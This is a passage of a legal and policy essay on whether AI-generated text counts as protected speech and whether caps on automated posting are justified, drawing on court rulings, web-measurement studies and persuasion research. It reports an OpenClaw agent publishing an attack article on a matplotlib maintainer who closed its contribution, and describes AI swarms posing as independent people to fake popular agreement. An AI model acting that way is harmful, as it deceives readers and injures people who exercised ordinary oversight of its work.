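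Barrett left the question open. No other justice joined her opinion, which concerned what platforms remove rather than what software writes. Lower courts have still used it. Barthold lists 2025 rulings by a federal appeals court in California and a state court in North Carolina, and complains that judges have treated questions she raised as if she had answered them. Other judges have relied on a footnote in the majority opinion that did not address algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. JOLT Digest mentions early rulings against Meta in the District of Columbia and against TikTok in New York.

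*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most direct ruling on generated text. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it first had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, whose speech courts protect. Conway wrote that it had not explained how they were alike, or why words that a language model strings together are speech. She thought the output resembled Barrett's second example more than the first, and said she was "not prepared"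 to treat it as speech at that stage.

Conway ruled on an early motion and left room for better arguments later, so people overstate the case when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as holding that chatbots have no First Amendment protection. FIRE urged an immediate appeal, but the case settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The harm also arose in a private conversation with a child, which is very different from a dispute over how many posts a campaign may send.

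As of early December 2026, no known appellate decision addresses whether generated text is speech, though pending cases may produce one. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude images. Techdirt considers the ban badly drafted and clearly too broad. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of a man killed at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she disputes OpenAI's free-speech defence.

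At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, speakers from the privacy group EPIC, a digital-rights group and the industry association NetChoice agreed that chatbots raise real free-speech interests. EPIC's Megan Iorio added that much of what developers do isn't expressive. Two of the speakers said that agents that act in the world pose a harder problem.

European judges would probably spend less time on this question. Article 10 protects receiving information as well as imparting it, and in Autronic AG v. Switzerland (1990), a case about a satellite dish, the European Court of Human Rights also applied it to the means of receiving information. A government would most likely still have to show that a cap was proportionate, though it could argue that text without a human author deserves less weight.

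### From an approved post to a swarm

The theory that automated output is unprotected works much better for some kinds of automation than for others. If an organiser who opposes a rent ordinance has a chatbot draft a post, then corrects and publishes it, the post is her speech on any view. It isn't automated speech, because she approved it.

Next, she writes a statement and sets a script to post it every morning in 30 neighbourhood groups. This is automated speech because nobody approves each posting, but she chose every word. *AI outputs are not protected speech* quotes Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who argued in 2019 that distance between a bot's creator and its speech should not reduce protection. They are surely right about a script like hers. But a spammer who posts one paragraph 10,000 times has also chosen every word, so he passes the copyright test too, and the test gives no grounds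 for limiting the crudest kind of flooding.

Now suppose she gives an agent a standing instruction to answer anyone who asks about the ordinance, oppose it for two reasons she supplies, quote its text accurately and never attack anyone by name. The agent writes 200 different replies a day. She can't predict their wording, but she can predict their position, reasons and tone. A strict reading of *Of Slop and Swarms* counts against her, because she contributed nothing to any particular reply. Yet the essay also says that output should be protected when it predictably carries out human choices, as the agent's replies do.

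Barrett's first example closely resembles this case, since in both a person made the expressive choice and software carried it out unsupervised. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that human speech stays protected when a language model amplifies it. Courts are beginning to hold people responsible for what their agents do. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that when an agent gets into a computer system, a person is doing the "accessing" under federal hacking law, though Techdirt notes that it may be hard to say which person. The ruling interprets only one statute, but it would be odd to blame the organiser for a reply that defames her landlord and then deny that the replies are her speech when the state wants to limit them.

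In the most extreme case, she tells 1,000 agents to defeat the ordinance and leaves the rest to them. One argues that rents are too high, another that they are too low, and a third pretends to be a retired nurse. She might disown many of these posts if she read them, so it is hard to call them her message. Here Salib's argument and the copyright test are both persuasive. Some of them may still change readers' minds, so a listener-based theory would give the posts a little protection.

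The state would have trouble limiting the campaign on this basis because its operator can easily move back along the spectrum toward human authorship. She can ask a chatbot for a one-page guide to the campaign's arguments, read it, change a line and tell the 1,000 agents to follow it. After five minutes' work, the posts arguably have a human author, and readers face as many of them as before. A court could call her contribution a pretext, but it would then have to decide how much thought speakers must put into their opinions, a test judges have never applied to people who sign form letters.

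### What the theory would do for the model laws

Law A covers everything from the morning script to the swarm, so the theory can justify only part of it. The theory could still help the state against a challenge to the entire statute, because limits on unprotected output would count among the law's legitimate applications. The result might depend on whether a judge counts posts or people. If the law blocks 9,000 posts from three swarms and 1,000 posts from 100 obedient agents, most of the blocked posts are unprotected, but nearly all the affected people are exercising their rights.

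A narrower version of law A could cap only posts whose position no person chose. To enforce it, officials would need to see instructions and chat logs, not just count posts. People who post under a pen name would have to hand over their drafts to prove that they had thought about their posts.

Defending Law B hardly requires the theory, because courts have upheld strict limits on recorded political calls even though those calls contain a person's own words.

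If automated output were not protected speech, Law C would in theory gain the most, because it restricts campaigning and would otherwise face strict scrutiny. But campaigns are the speakers most likely to have a position and a message guide. A candidate's agent that tells voters about her housing policy is plainly carrying out her choices, so the rule against equalizing voices would apply to the agent's speech.

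For law D, the theory weakens the claims of the people behind the slowed accounts but does not affect the platform's claim. A magazine that prints computer-written poems still chooses what to print. The platform's claim is most vulnerable to Barrett's question about its own software. If the platform ranks posts by detailed rules that its staff wrote, it can argue that the state is overriding human choices. If its software only shows people more of what they clicked on, the state can argue that nobody made an expressive choice. A court that follows the August 2026 San Jose ruling on recommendations would probably agree with the state.

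## Evidence on flooding and on limits

A government defending a cap on automated speech in an American or European court would need evidence that floods of such speech do real harm and that the cap would reduce that harm. Researchers have measured fairly well how much web text involves AI. They know less about how much of it people see and how it affects them, and almost nothing about whether a cap on posts would help.

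### How much software produces

Most of the measurements come from detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote or edited a text, but detectors don't count automated speech. A detector may flag a column that a consultant had a chatbot write, even if the consultant read it before publishing it. It should not flag a hand-typed paragraph that a spammer's script posts 10,000 times. Very short texts also give detectors too little evidence, so studies of social media tend to leave out posts of fewer than 50 words, including many replies.

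Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate for the web as a whole in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran two detectors and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often each one flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

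*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of the same archive, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages collected in July 2026. The comparable estimate from Visokay and colleagues for English-language pages was 33 percent. Pew reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for text that detectors miss. That probably explains much of the gap, but a court should still be wary of any single number when two teams using one archive differ threefold.

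Both figures include old pages, which lowers them. Pew Research Center found signs of AI on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive instead and classified about 35 percent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

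The AI-generated share of new online articles may have stopped growing. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study of 55,400 English-language articles by the marketing firm Graphite, found that about 50% of new articles were mainly AI-generated in early 2025 and that the share was still about 50% a year later. Three AI detectors showed the same trend. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because such articles do badly in search results.

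Estimates for video are rougher. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI videos people generate in order to calculate how much electricity they use. It combines monitoring of two services with counts published by six other providers, and estimates 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos for 2026, including clips that nobody posted. Grok Imagine alone accounts for 3.8 billion.

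### How much people see

To use the marketplace rationale, a state has to show that automated material reaches people and hinders them. Production figures don't show this, because a page that nobody opens takes up no one's attention.

Search engines seem to filter out much AI-generated text. According to To Vima, Graphite found that people wrote 86 percent of the articles that ranked highest on Google and 82 percent of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages on the best-connected sites, a few hundred platforms and institutions, and on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers. They measured links rather than visitors, so this is only indirect evidence of what people read.

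Music gives the clearest contrast between what software produces and what people hear. ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* reports that AI-generated tracks made up 10 percent of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer at the start of 2025 and later 44 percent. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that by June 2026 they exceeded half on peak days, at about 90,000 tracks a day. Yet AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning someone was manipulating the count to collect royalties. Perhaps two to five of every 1,000 streams, then, came from a person listening to an AI track.

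Deezer has kept the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations since 2025, which is close to what law D would require. It credits this policy for the tracks' low share of listening. The figures can't confirm that, because nobody knows how many people would have listened if Deezer had recommended the tracks. Its survey of 9,000 people suggests that listeners wouldn't have avoided AI music by ear, since 97 percent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. Deezer sells its detector, so it benefits if people believe that detection works.

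Social media feeds look worse. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes data from Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors. Users of Pangram's browser extension agreed to share results for roughly a million posts they came across over two months in 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reproduces the share of posts that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated.

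| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

*As social networks fill up with AI slop* reports that, on average, 13.8 percent of what the extension scanned was AI text. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, believes this understates the problem, since people who install a detector probably avoid AI text. The figure could also be too high if people install detectors because their feeds are unusually full of it. On Reddit, people wrote 98 percent of the replies long enough for a detector to read.

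For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, the video software company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account, scrolled through the first 500 videos and judged 294 of them, or 59 percent, to be low-quality AI content. The same experiment on YouTube's short-video feed found 104, or 21 percent. Each figure comes from a single account, and Kapwing's staff decided by eye what counted. A new account also sees what the platform shows before it has any data on the user, so the results don't describe an ordinary user's feed.

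Fortune (2026) also reports data from the internet company Cloudflare showing that bots made 61.9 percent of search requests and people made 38.1 percent. This isn't evidence of flooding, because a request fetches something and the figure doesn't measure how much bots post. Law A would not limit any of these requests.

The marketplace rationale therefore has its best evidence in feeds, but that evidence doesn't favour a cap per person. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors. Among authors with at least two posts, the fifth who relied most on AI averaged 5.3 posts in the data over nine months, compared with 3.9 for the fifth who relied on it least. Even if the data had missed nine in ten of their posts, the heaviest AI users would have published about once every five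 days, far below the 50 posts a day that Law A allows. AI text on LinkedIn seems to come from very many people who each post a little, so a cap per person wouldn't reduce it.

When an author's post scored 0.1 higher for AI on a scale from 0 to 1, it got about 1.5 percent more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. Length, fewer links and direct requests to comment or follow explained nearly all of the difference. The study didn't assign anyone to use AI, so it can't show that AI caused the extra engagement, and software may have written some of the comments.

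### Whether volume drowns people out

There is little evidence that flooding buries other speech, even in the best-known case. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017) estimated that the government fabricates 448 million comments a year, a figure Tim Wu uses in his account of flooding. They extrapolated to the whole country from more than 43,000 posts in the leaked emails of a propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in southern China.

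King and his colleagues estimated that the government fabricated about one in 178 posts on commercial sites, too few to bury everything else by sheer quantity. But the posts came in bursts, often when officials feared protest, so they could still have made up a large share of one discussion on one afternoon. The study is good evidence of what the government was trying to do, but the researchers didn't measure whether readers lost track of the criticism. Government employees wrote the posts by hand as part of their jobs, so a law on automated speech would not have covered them.

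Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web carries a narrower range of ideas as AI text spreads, a question closer to the marketplace rationale. They compared 33 monthly samples of new websites from 2022 to 2025. AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and months with more AI text had less variety overall. They found no significant rise in factual errors, although most of the Americans they surveyed believed errors were increasing.

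Those results support a legislature worried about repetition more than one worried about falsehood, but the support is weak. AI text rose throughout the period, so anything else that changed steadily would have shown the same correlation. Similarity was also low in both groups, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The study did not measure whether the similarity caused any reader to miss an argument.

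Researchers could settle much of this by giving people feeds with different proportions of automated posts about, say, a rent ordinance, and then asking which arguments they remembered on each side. No known study has done this at a realistic scale, so Hurwitz's claim that noise eventually makes good information useless remains plausible but untested.

### Whether volume persuades

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, posted heavily on Twitter during the American election campaign. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with surveys they answered before and after the vote. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, an average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with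 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

The finding weakens the claim that volume alone moves elections. But the researchers knew which posts had appeared in a person's feed, not which ones the person read, and 1,500 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, add that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that its human staff could not adapt as quickly as software can.

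Psychologists have better evidence about repetition, which Lord Bingham feared. People are more inclined to believe a statement they have encountered before, even when they know enough to reject it, an effect discussed in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). In *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Belief kept rising, but the second encounter added the most and each later one added less.

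If political claims work the same way, a cap of 50 posts a day is far too high to prevent the effect, because a campaign gets most of the benefit by reaching the same person twice. But political claims may work differently, since Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) report in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that opinions and voting preferences can keep shifting as people see more content with the same bias. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who already distrusted scientific authority found the messages harder to follow and more exhausting, and became less willing to support action. This supports Bingham's worry about tired audiences, although here the repetition worked against the side sending the messages.

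Real campaigns last for months, which researchers can't easily reproduce. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that one short article or video clip can influence people for up to a week, but calculated that measuring the cumulative effect of repeated exposure would take an unrealistic number of participants. A state may therefore be right that automated repetition slowly changes minds and still have no experiment to show a judge.

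### Conversation and reach

AI can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Conversations with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points more than in a control group, compared with about 7 points for a fixed 200-word message from the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, an earlier model, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

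Most of the persuasive effect came from factual claims. Telling the model to supply information made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

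Opponents of caps can use most of this evidence. The marketplace of ideas is meant for persuading people with information, and the most effective form of persuasion was a discussion that lasted nine minutes on average. Law A would restrict that form most. The average conversation had seven turns, so an agent that answered people in public threads would use up its 50 posts after seven conversations, while another agent could post 50 slogans. Supporters of regulation can use the finding on accuracy, but it supports rules against deception rather than caps.

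The experiments didn't test volume. Participants were paid and heard from one model at a time, and nobody argued the other side. As their titles indicate, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, both from 2026, extend the evidence to comparisons with human experts and to political action. But testing persuasion in dialogue doesn't measure the effect of a flood of machine-generated speech.

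The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused on how persuasive messages are when they should have focused on how many people see them. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than the typical item, while hardly any message is even ten times as persuasive as average. If a message changes the mind of one reader in 1,000 and 10,000 people see it, ten change their minds. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that to 20, while showing it to a million people would raise it to 1,000.

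This argument supports Miller's focus on audience size, and it helps law D more than law A, which counts posts instead of readers.

### Swarms

Schroeder and colleagues worry about a newer kind of campaign, the malicious swarm, which they define as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets were easy to spot because they copied and pasted. A swarm could pose as independent people in many communities and make a fringe opinion look like common sense.

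They present these harms as conditional and don't measure them. They also predict that if feeds fill with machine-written posts, readers and ranking software may fall back on follower counts and fame as signs of trustworthiness, so ordinary people would lose their audience while celebrities kept theirs. Flooding would then increase inequality between speakers even if all of them could use the same writing software.

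Small experiments suggest that what the agents do matters more than how many there are. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants were more persuaded after watching a second AI agent accept the argument than after watching it refuse. Before the second agent changed its position, its presence made participants less receptive than a control group, and the researchers concluded that merely adding agents is not enough. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) put participants in a group chat with three AI agents that all opposed them, split, or gradually changed sides. The chat was much smaller than a platform with thousands of agents, but it is the right kind of test for false popularity.

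If apparent agreement is what persuades people, a swarm can stay under law A's cap without losing much influence. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for suspicious coordination, submit to audits and offer users an optional setting that marks or hides posts likely to come from swarms, but they don't propose a cap. They accept that attackers will adapt, and that software may mistake real grassroots campaigns for swarms, since people also act in sudden bursts.

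### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

The largest experiment with limits took place on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Users could once forward a message to more than 200 chats at a time. In 2018, after false rumours on the service contributed to mob killings in India, the company cut the limit to 20 chats worldwide and five in India. In January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit to all users. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards to one chat at a time.

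WhatsApp said that forwarding fell by 25 percent after the earlier limits, and that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70 percent after the 2020 change. Outsiders can't check these figures, because the messages are encrypted and the company holds the data. WhatsApp also didn't report whether people believed fewer rumours. Some users presumably copied the text and pasted it into a new message, which the service doesn't count as a forward.

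Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested forwarding limits with a model from epidemiology. They treated a message like an infection that passes between people who share groups, and built the network from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the model, forwarding limits slowed messages considerably, but a very contagious message still spread through the network. A delay can help when fact-checkers or police need a few hours, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who eventually see the message.

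Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) gave a theoretical reason for such limits in *Learning through the Grapevine and the Impact of the Breadth and Depth of Social Networks*. People distort messages as they pass them on, by accident or on purpose. If a platform caps how many times users can relay a message, or how many people each user can send it to, fewer messages arrive, but a larger fraction of them have been relayed only a few times and are less distorted. This improves the ratio of true to false messages without anyone checking content. It is the best formal support for the marketplace rationale, but it concerns relayed messages, so it doesn't apply to a program that writes 10,000 original falsehoods.

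Reducing people's exposure to false rumours may not change their beliefs. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues paid volunteers to turn off automatic downloads of images and videos in WhatsApp. The volunteers remembered seeing fewer false rumours, but the researchers detected no significant change in the volunteers' beliefs.

WhatsApp's limits also work by making forwarding take more effort. Someone who wants to forward a rumour to 50 chats has to repeat the action ten times, and most people don't bother. Repetition doesn't deter software, so evidence about people forwarding messages supports law B or law D less than it first appears to. A limit on automated speech has to cap each sender's total, which requires recognising the sender.

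### Caps where the institution knows the sender

Publishers and funders have begun to limit submissions. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to new stories after receiving about 500 machine-written ones that month alongside 700 by people. Amazon later limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day, which still allows 1,095 a year. The limit can therefore stop only the most extreme accounts, and Amazon has published no figures on whether it did.

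In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, set a much tighter quota of six applications a year from each lead researcher. One person had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had written some of the applications it was getting. Few researchers had ever submitted more than six, so the quota fits the marketplace rationale by burdening hardly anyone while freeing time for reviewers, who have to read every application.

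The agency can do this because it reads the applications itself and researchers apply under their own names. Neither is true under Law A. No known study examines X's daily limit, though X could easily measure its effect on spam, useful bots and ordinary heavy users. Other platforms could run a better test by capping automated accounts in some groups and not in others.

### Whether limits equalize

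Economists and political scientists have tested the equalization rationale more thoroughly than the marketplace rationale, though only for limits on money. For *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2021), Fournaies collected data on more than 70,000 candidates for the British Parliament between 1885 and 2019. Parliament changed the formula for spending limits, which sometimes raised the limits in some constituencies but not others, so he could compare the two groups. Where limits rose, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising. Fewer people stood, contests became less close, and sitting members gained a bigger advantage in both money and votes.

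*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in Brazil. A 2015 reform capped spending in most mayoral races at 70 percent of the highest amount any candidate in the town had spent in 2012, but never below about R$100,000. This floor allowed a comparison between towns with tighter and looser limits. Where the top spender had used R$110,000, the new limit was about 91 percent of the old maximum, and where the top spender had used R$150,000, it was 70 percent. Towns with tighter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and re-elected their mayors less often.

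Both studies weaken Buckley's prediction that equal caps may hurt little-known candidates, and the complaint that politicians write limits to protect themselves. In Europe, a government defending law C could cite them as evidence that equalizing rules achieve their aim. In the United States they would make little difference, because the Supreme Court rejected the aim itself.

The British and Brazilian evidence doesn't show that a cap on posts would have the same effect, because those limits restrained expensive campaigning, while automated posts cost next to nothing. A country that adopted law C could test the effect by copying the Brazilian design and giving otherwise similar constituencies different allowances.

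## AI agents that speak for their users

Candidates and campaign groups register with election authorities, so a state that gave each of them an equal allowance of posts could identify them all. Almost nobody else registers before speaking. To cap everyone's automated posts, as law A does, legislators have to decide which person a program's posts count toward. AI agents make that harder because their role can range from correcting a person's spelling to running a campaign that the person never looks at.

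Suppose a tenant asks her AI agent to complain to her landlord about a broken boiler and to keep writing until he answers. The agent sends one message and four reminders. Nobody approved the reminders individually, so they are automated speech, but they are plainly still her complaint.

A job seeker may have an agent apply for 100 jobs. Each employer advertised for applications and receives only one from that person. The problem arises when everyone does this. If 1,000 people compete for 1,000 jobs and each sends 100 applications instead of ten, the average employer has to read 100 instead of ten, and the same number of people find work. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45 percent more than a year earlier.

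An organiser may also tell an agent to argue against a rent ordinance wherever the subject comes up. The agent may then write to thousands of strangers who did not ask to hear from her.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Many of the agents that posted in public in 2026 ran on OpenClaw, which DW describes as a platform for building agents that can run on a user's own device and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. Moltbook, a forum for these agents that looked like Reddit, opened in late January. Within days, the agents seemed to be founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity.

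According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), agents on Moltbook follow text files written by humans, which set their beliefs, personality, posting rules and habits of engagement. Owners also decide which topics their agents take up, though some leave them more freedom than others. There is therefore at least some case that most of these agents pass the human-contribution test that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay borrows from copyright law.

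One agent on Moltbook, eudaemon_0, posted mostly about how agents can trust each other, which matched its job of building a security tool for its user. *Autoreflection* (2026) counts 310 posts and 6,224 comments from it over eleven days, or 594 items a day. Some of its comments of 500 characters or more appeared within milliseconds of each other, so nobody can have approved them one at a time. A cap of 50 items a day would have allowed 550 of its 6,534 posts and comments. In another dataset, described in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), Moltbook's busiest poster published 6,384 posts in 15 days.

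In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify which agents were acting alone. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, check the forum and decide whether to post, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 percent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 55 percent scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human prompting. When a security breach closed the forum for 44 hours and logged out every agent, the irregular accounts came back first, as expected if people were operating them closely.

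Uneven timing can have other causes, such as a crash, and Li's measures of content and ownership did not match it. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of two months of Moltbook data, concludes that researchers could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or simply a person posting. Even perfect timing data would not settle the legal question, because someone who tells an agent to post immediately breaks its rhythm without reading what it sends.

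An agent can also do damage that has nothing to do with volume. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month, as a volunteer. Coding agents had sent the project so many poor contributions that its maintainers began to require a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change. In February 2026 Shambaugh closed a contribution from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an angry article attacking him (Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026)). He had learned from its website that it was an agent, according to a report by Mossdorf in *WTF*. The person running the agent later came forward, according to the title of a follow-up by Shambaugh listed in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

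Law A would have allowed that article and 49 more the same day. A rule about who is responsible for an agent would have helped Shambaugh more. Moltbook's first terms made the agents themselves responsible for their posts, which left an injured person with nobody to sue. DigitalToday reports that after Meta bought the site, new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do.

### Five ways to count

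The effect of a cap of 50 a day can depend heavily on what the legislature counts. A firm with 200 employees might run 10,000 accounts with 100 agents, while a tenants' organiser has one account and one agent.

| What the law counts | The firm's daily total | The organiser's daily total | Easiest way around the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per account | 500,000 | 50 | Open more accounts |
| Posts per agent | 5,000 | 50 | Start more agents |
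| Posts per principal | 50 | 50 | Borrow other people's allowances |
| Messages per recipient, at most one a day from each sender | One to every person it can reach | One to every person she can reach | Send under another name |
| Price, at one cent for each post after the first 50 | Any number; 500,000 cost $4,999.50 | Any number; 2,000 cost $19.50 | Pay |

A limit per account favours whoever has the most accounts. A limit per agent is hardly better, because copying an agent takes seconds and nobody has settled whether an agent that starts ten helpers counts as one agent or eleven. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the Moltbook breach, counted 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. A limit of 50 posts a day would have allowed 75 million posts a day if applied to each agent, but only about 850,000 if applied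 to each owner.

Even the cap per owner would have allowed about 20 times the forum's actual traffic, which Li puts at nearly 43,000 posts a day at the end of January. It would have restrained the busiest accounts but would not have limited the total. Moltbook had more success acting against particular accounts. Four accounts had produced 32 percent of comments, and their share fell to 0.5 percent after the company stepped in.

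Counting messages by recipient comes closest to measuring the burden on a listener, but 1,000 senders who each send one message a day still send that listener 1,000 messages. The law could instead let each person set a ceiling on unrequested automated messages, say 20 a day from all senders combined. Software would then have to choose which 20 to deliver. If it used a lottery among senders, each of the 1,000 would have a 2 percent chance of getting through, however many messages it had prepared. This works for inboxes. Public posts have no particular recipient, but a forum could apply the same kind of ceiling to a thread.

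Limiting messages by price doesn't require counting people. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar limit that would make a sender's computer do a small calculation for every email, which would take little computing for one email and a lot for a million. But a price is hardest on people with little money. The firm can treat $5,000 a day as an advertising budget, while $19.50 a day would cost the organiser over $7,000 a year. If the state collects the money, the price is also a tax on speech. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on ink and paper that exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, partly because the burden fell on only a few newspapers.

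### Identifying the person behind the agents

Counting by principal is the hardest of these rules to evade, but it requires knowing which agents belong to whom. Owners must sign up for Moltbook with an X account. After the purchase, a Meta executive quoted by TechRound described the result as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". But the agents are tied to accounts, and one person can hold several X accounts. A registry is also a target for thieves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with an access token exposed in the breach could have acted as that token's agent. Under a cap, the thief could also have used up the owner's allowance.

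Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a more private method in *Personhood credentials*. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing which one. An issuer, perhaps a government office, gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym on every service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even by comparing records.

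That protection defeats law A, which adds up a person's posts across platforms. Cryptographers had already found a way to do both. In 2006 Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues described a credential that works anonymously a fixed number of times in each period. Adapted to a cap of 50 posts a day, it would work like this:

1. The issuer checks the organiser's identity once and certifies a secret number, k, that stays on her phone. The issuer never learns k.
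2. Each time her agent posts, the phone calculates a serial number s = F(k, d, i). Here d is the date, i is a whole number from 1 to 50, and F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know k.
3. The phone attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that s came from a certified k and a permitted i.
4. Platforms compare s with a shared list of the serial numbers used that day and reject repeats.

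Only 50 values of i are permitted, so a fifty-first post has to reuse a serial number. The platforms see 50 numbers that have no visible connection to each other or to her.

The mathematics doesn't help a person whom the issuer turns away for lack of documents. Nor does it show whether a post needed a serial number. An agent that works through its user's browser can submit a post exactly as she would, so the platform may mistake it for typed text, which law A exempts. A state could prevent this by requiring a serial number for every post, including typed ones, but then nobody could post without a credential. The anonymity cases would count heavily against such a rule even if the credential revealed no names.

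### Lending and pooling

If the firm's 200 employees each lend it their daily allowance of 50 posts, it may send 10,050 posts a day, including its own 50. Federal election law forbids giving money to a candidate in another person's name, so a company can't reimburse its staff for donations. A legislature could likewise ban payment for allowances. Without a ban, the firm could pay 1,000 strangers a dollar a day each for their allowances and get 50,000 posts at two cents apiece.

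But people also join organisations in order to speak together. If 200 members of a tenants' union lend it their allowances so that its agent can answer 10,000 questions a day, the allowances add up just as they do for the firm, but the union is speaking for its members, as it was formed to do. A ban on paying for allowances would separate the two cases fairly well, since the union's members lend theirs for free. It would miss an employer who only hints that he would like his employees to lend him theirs.

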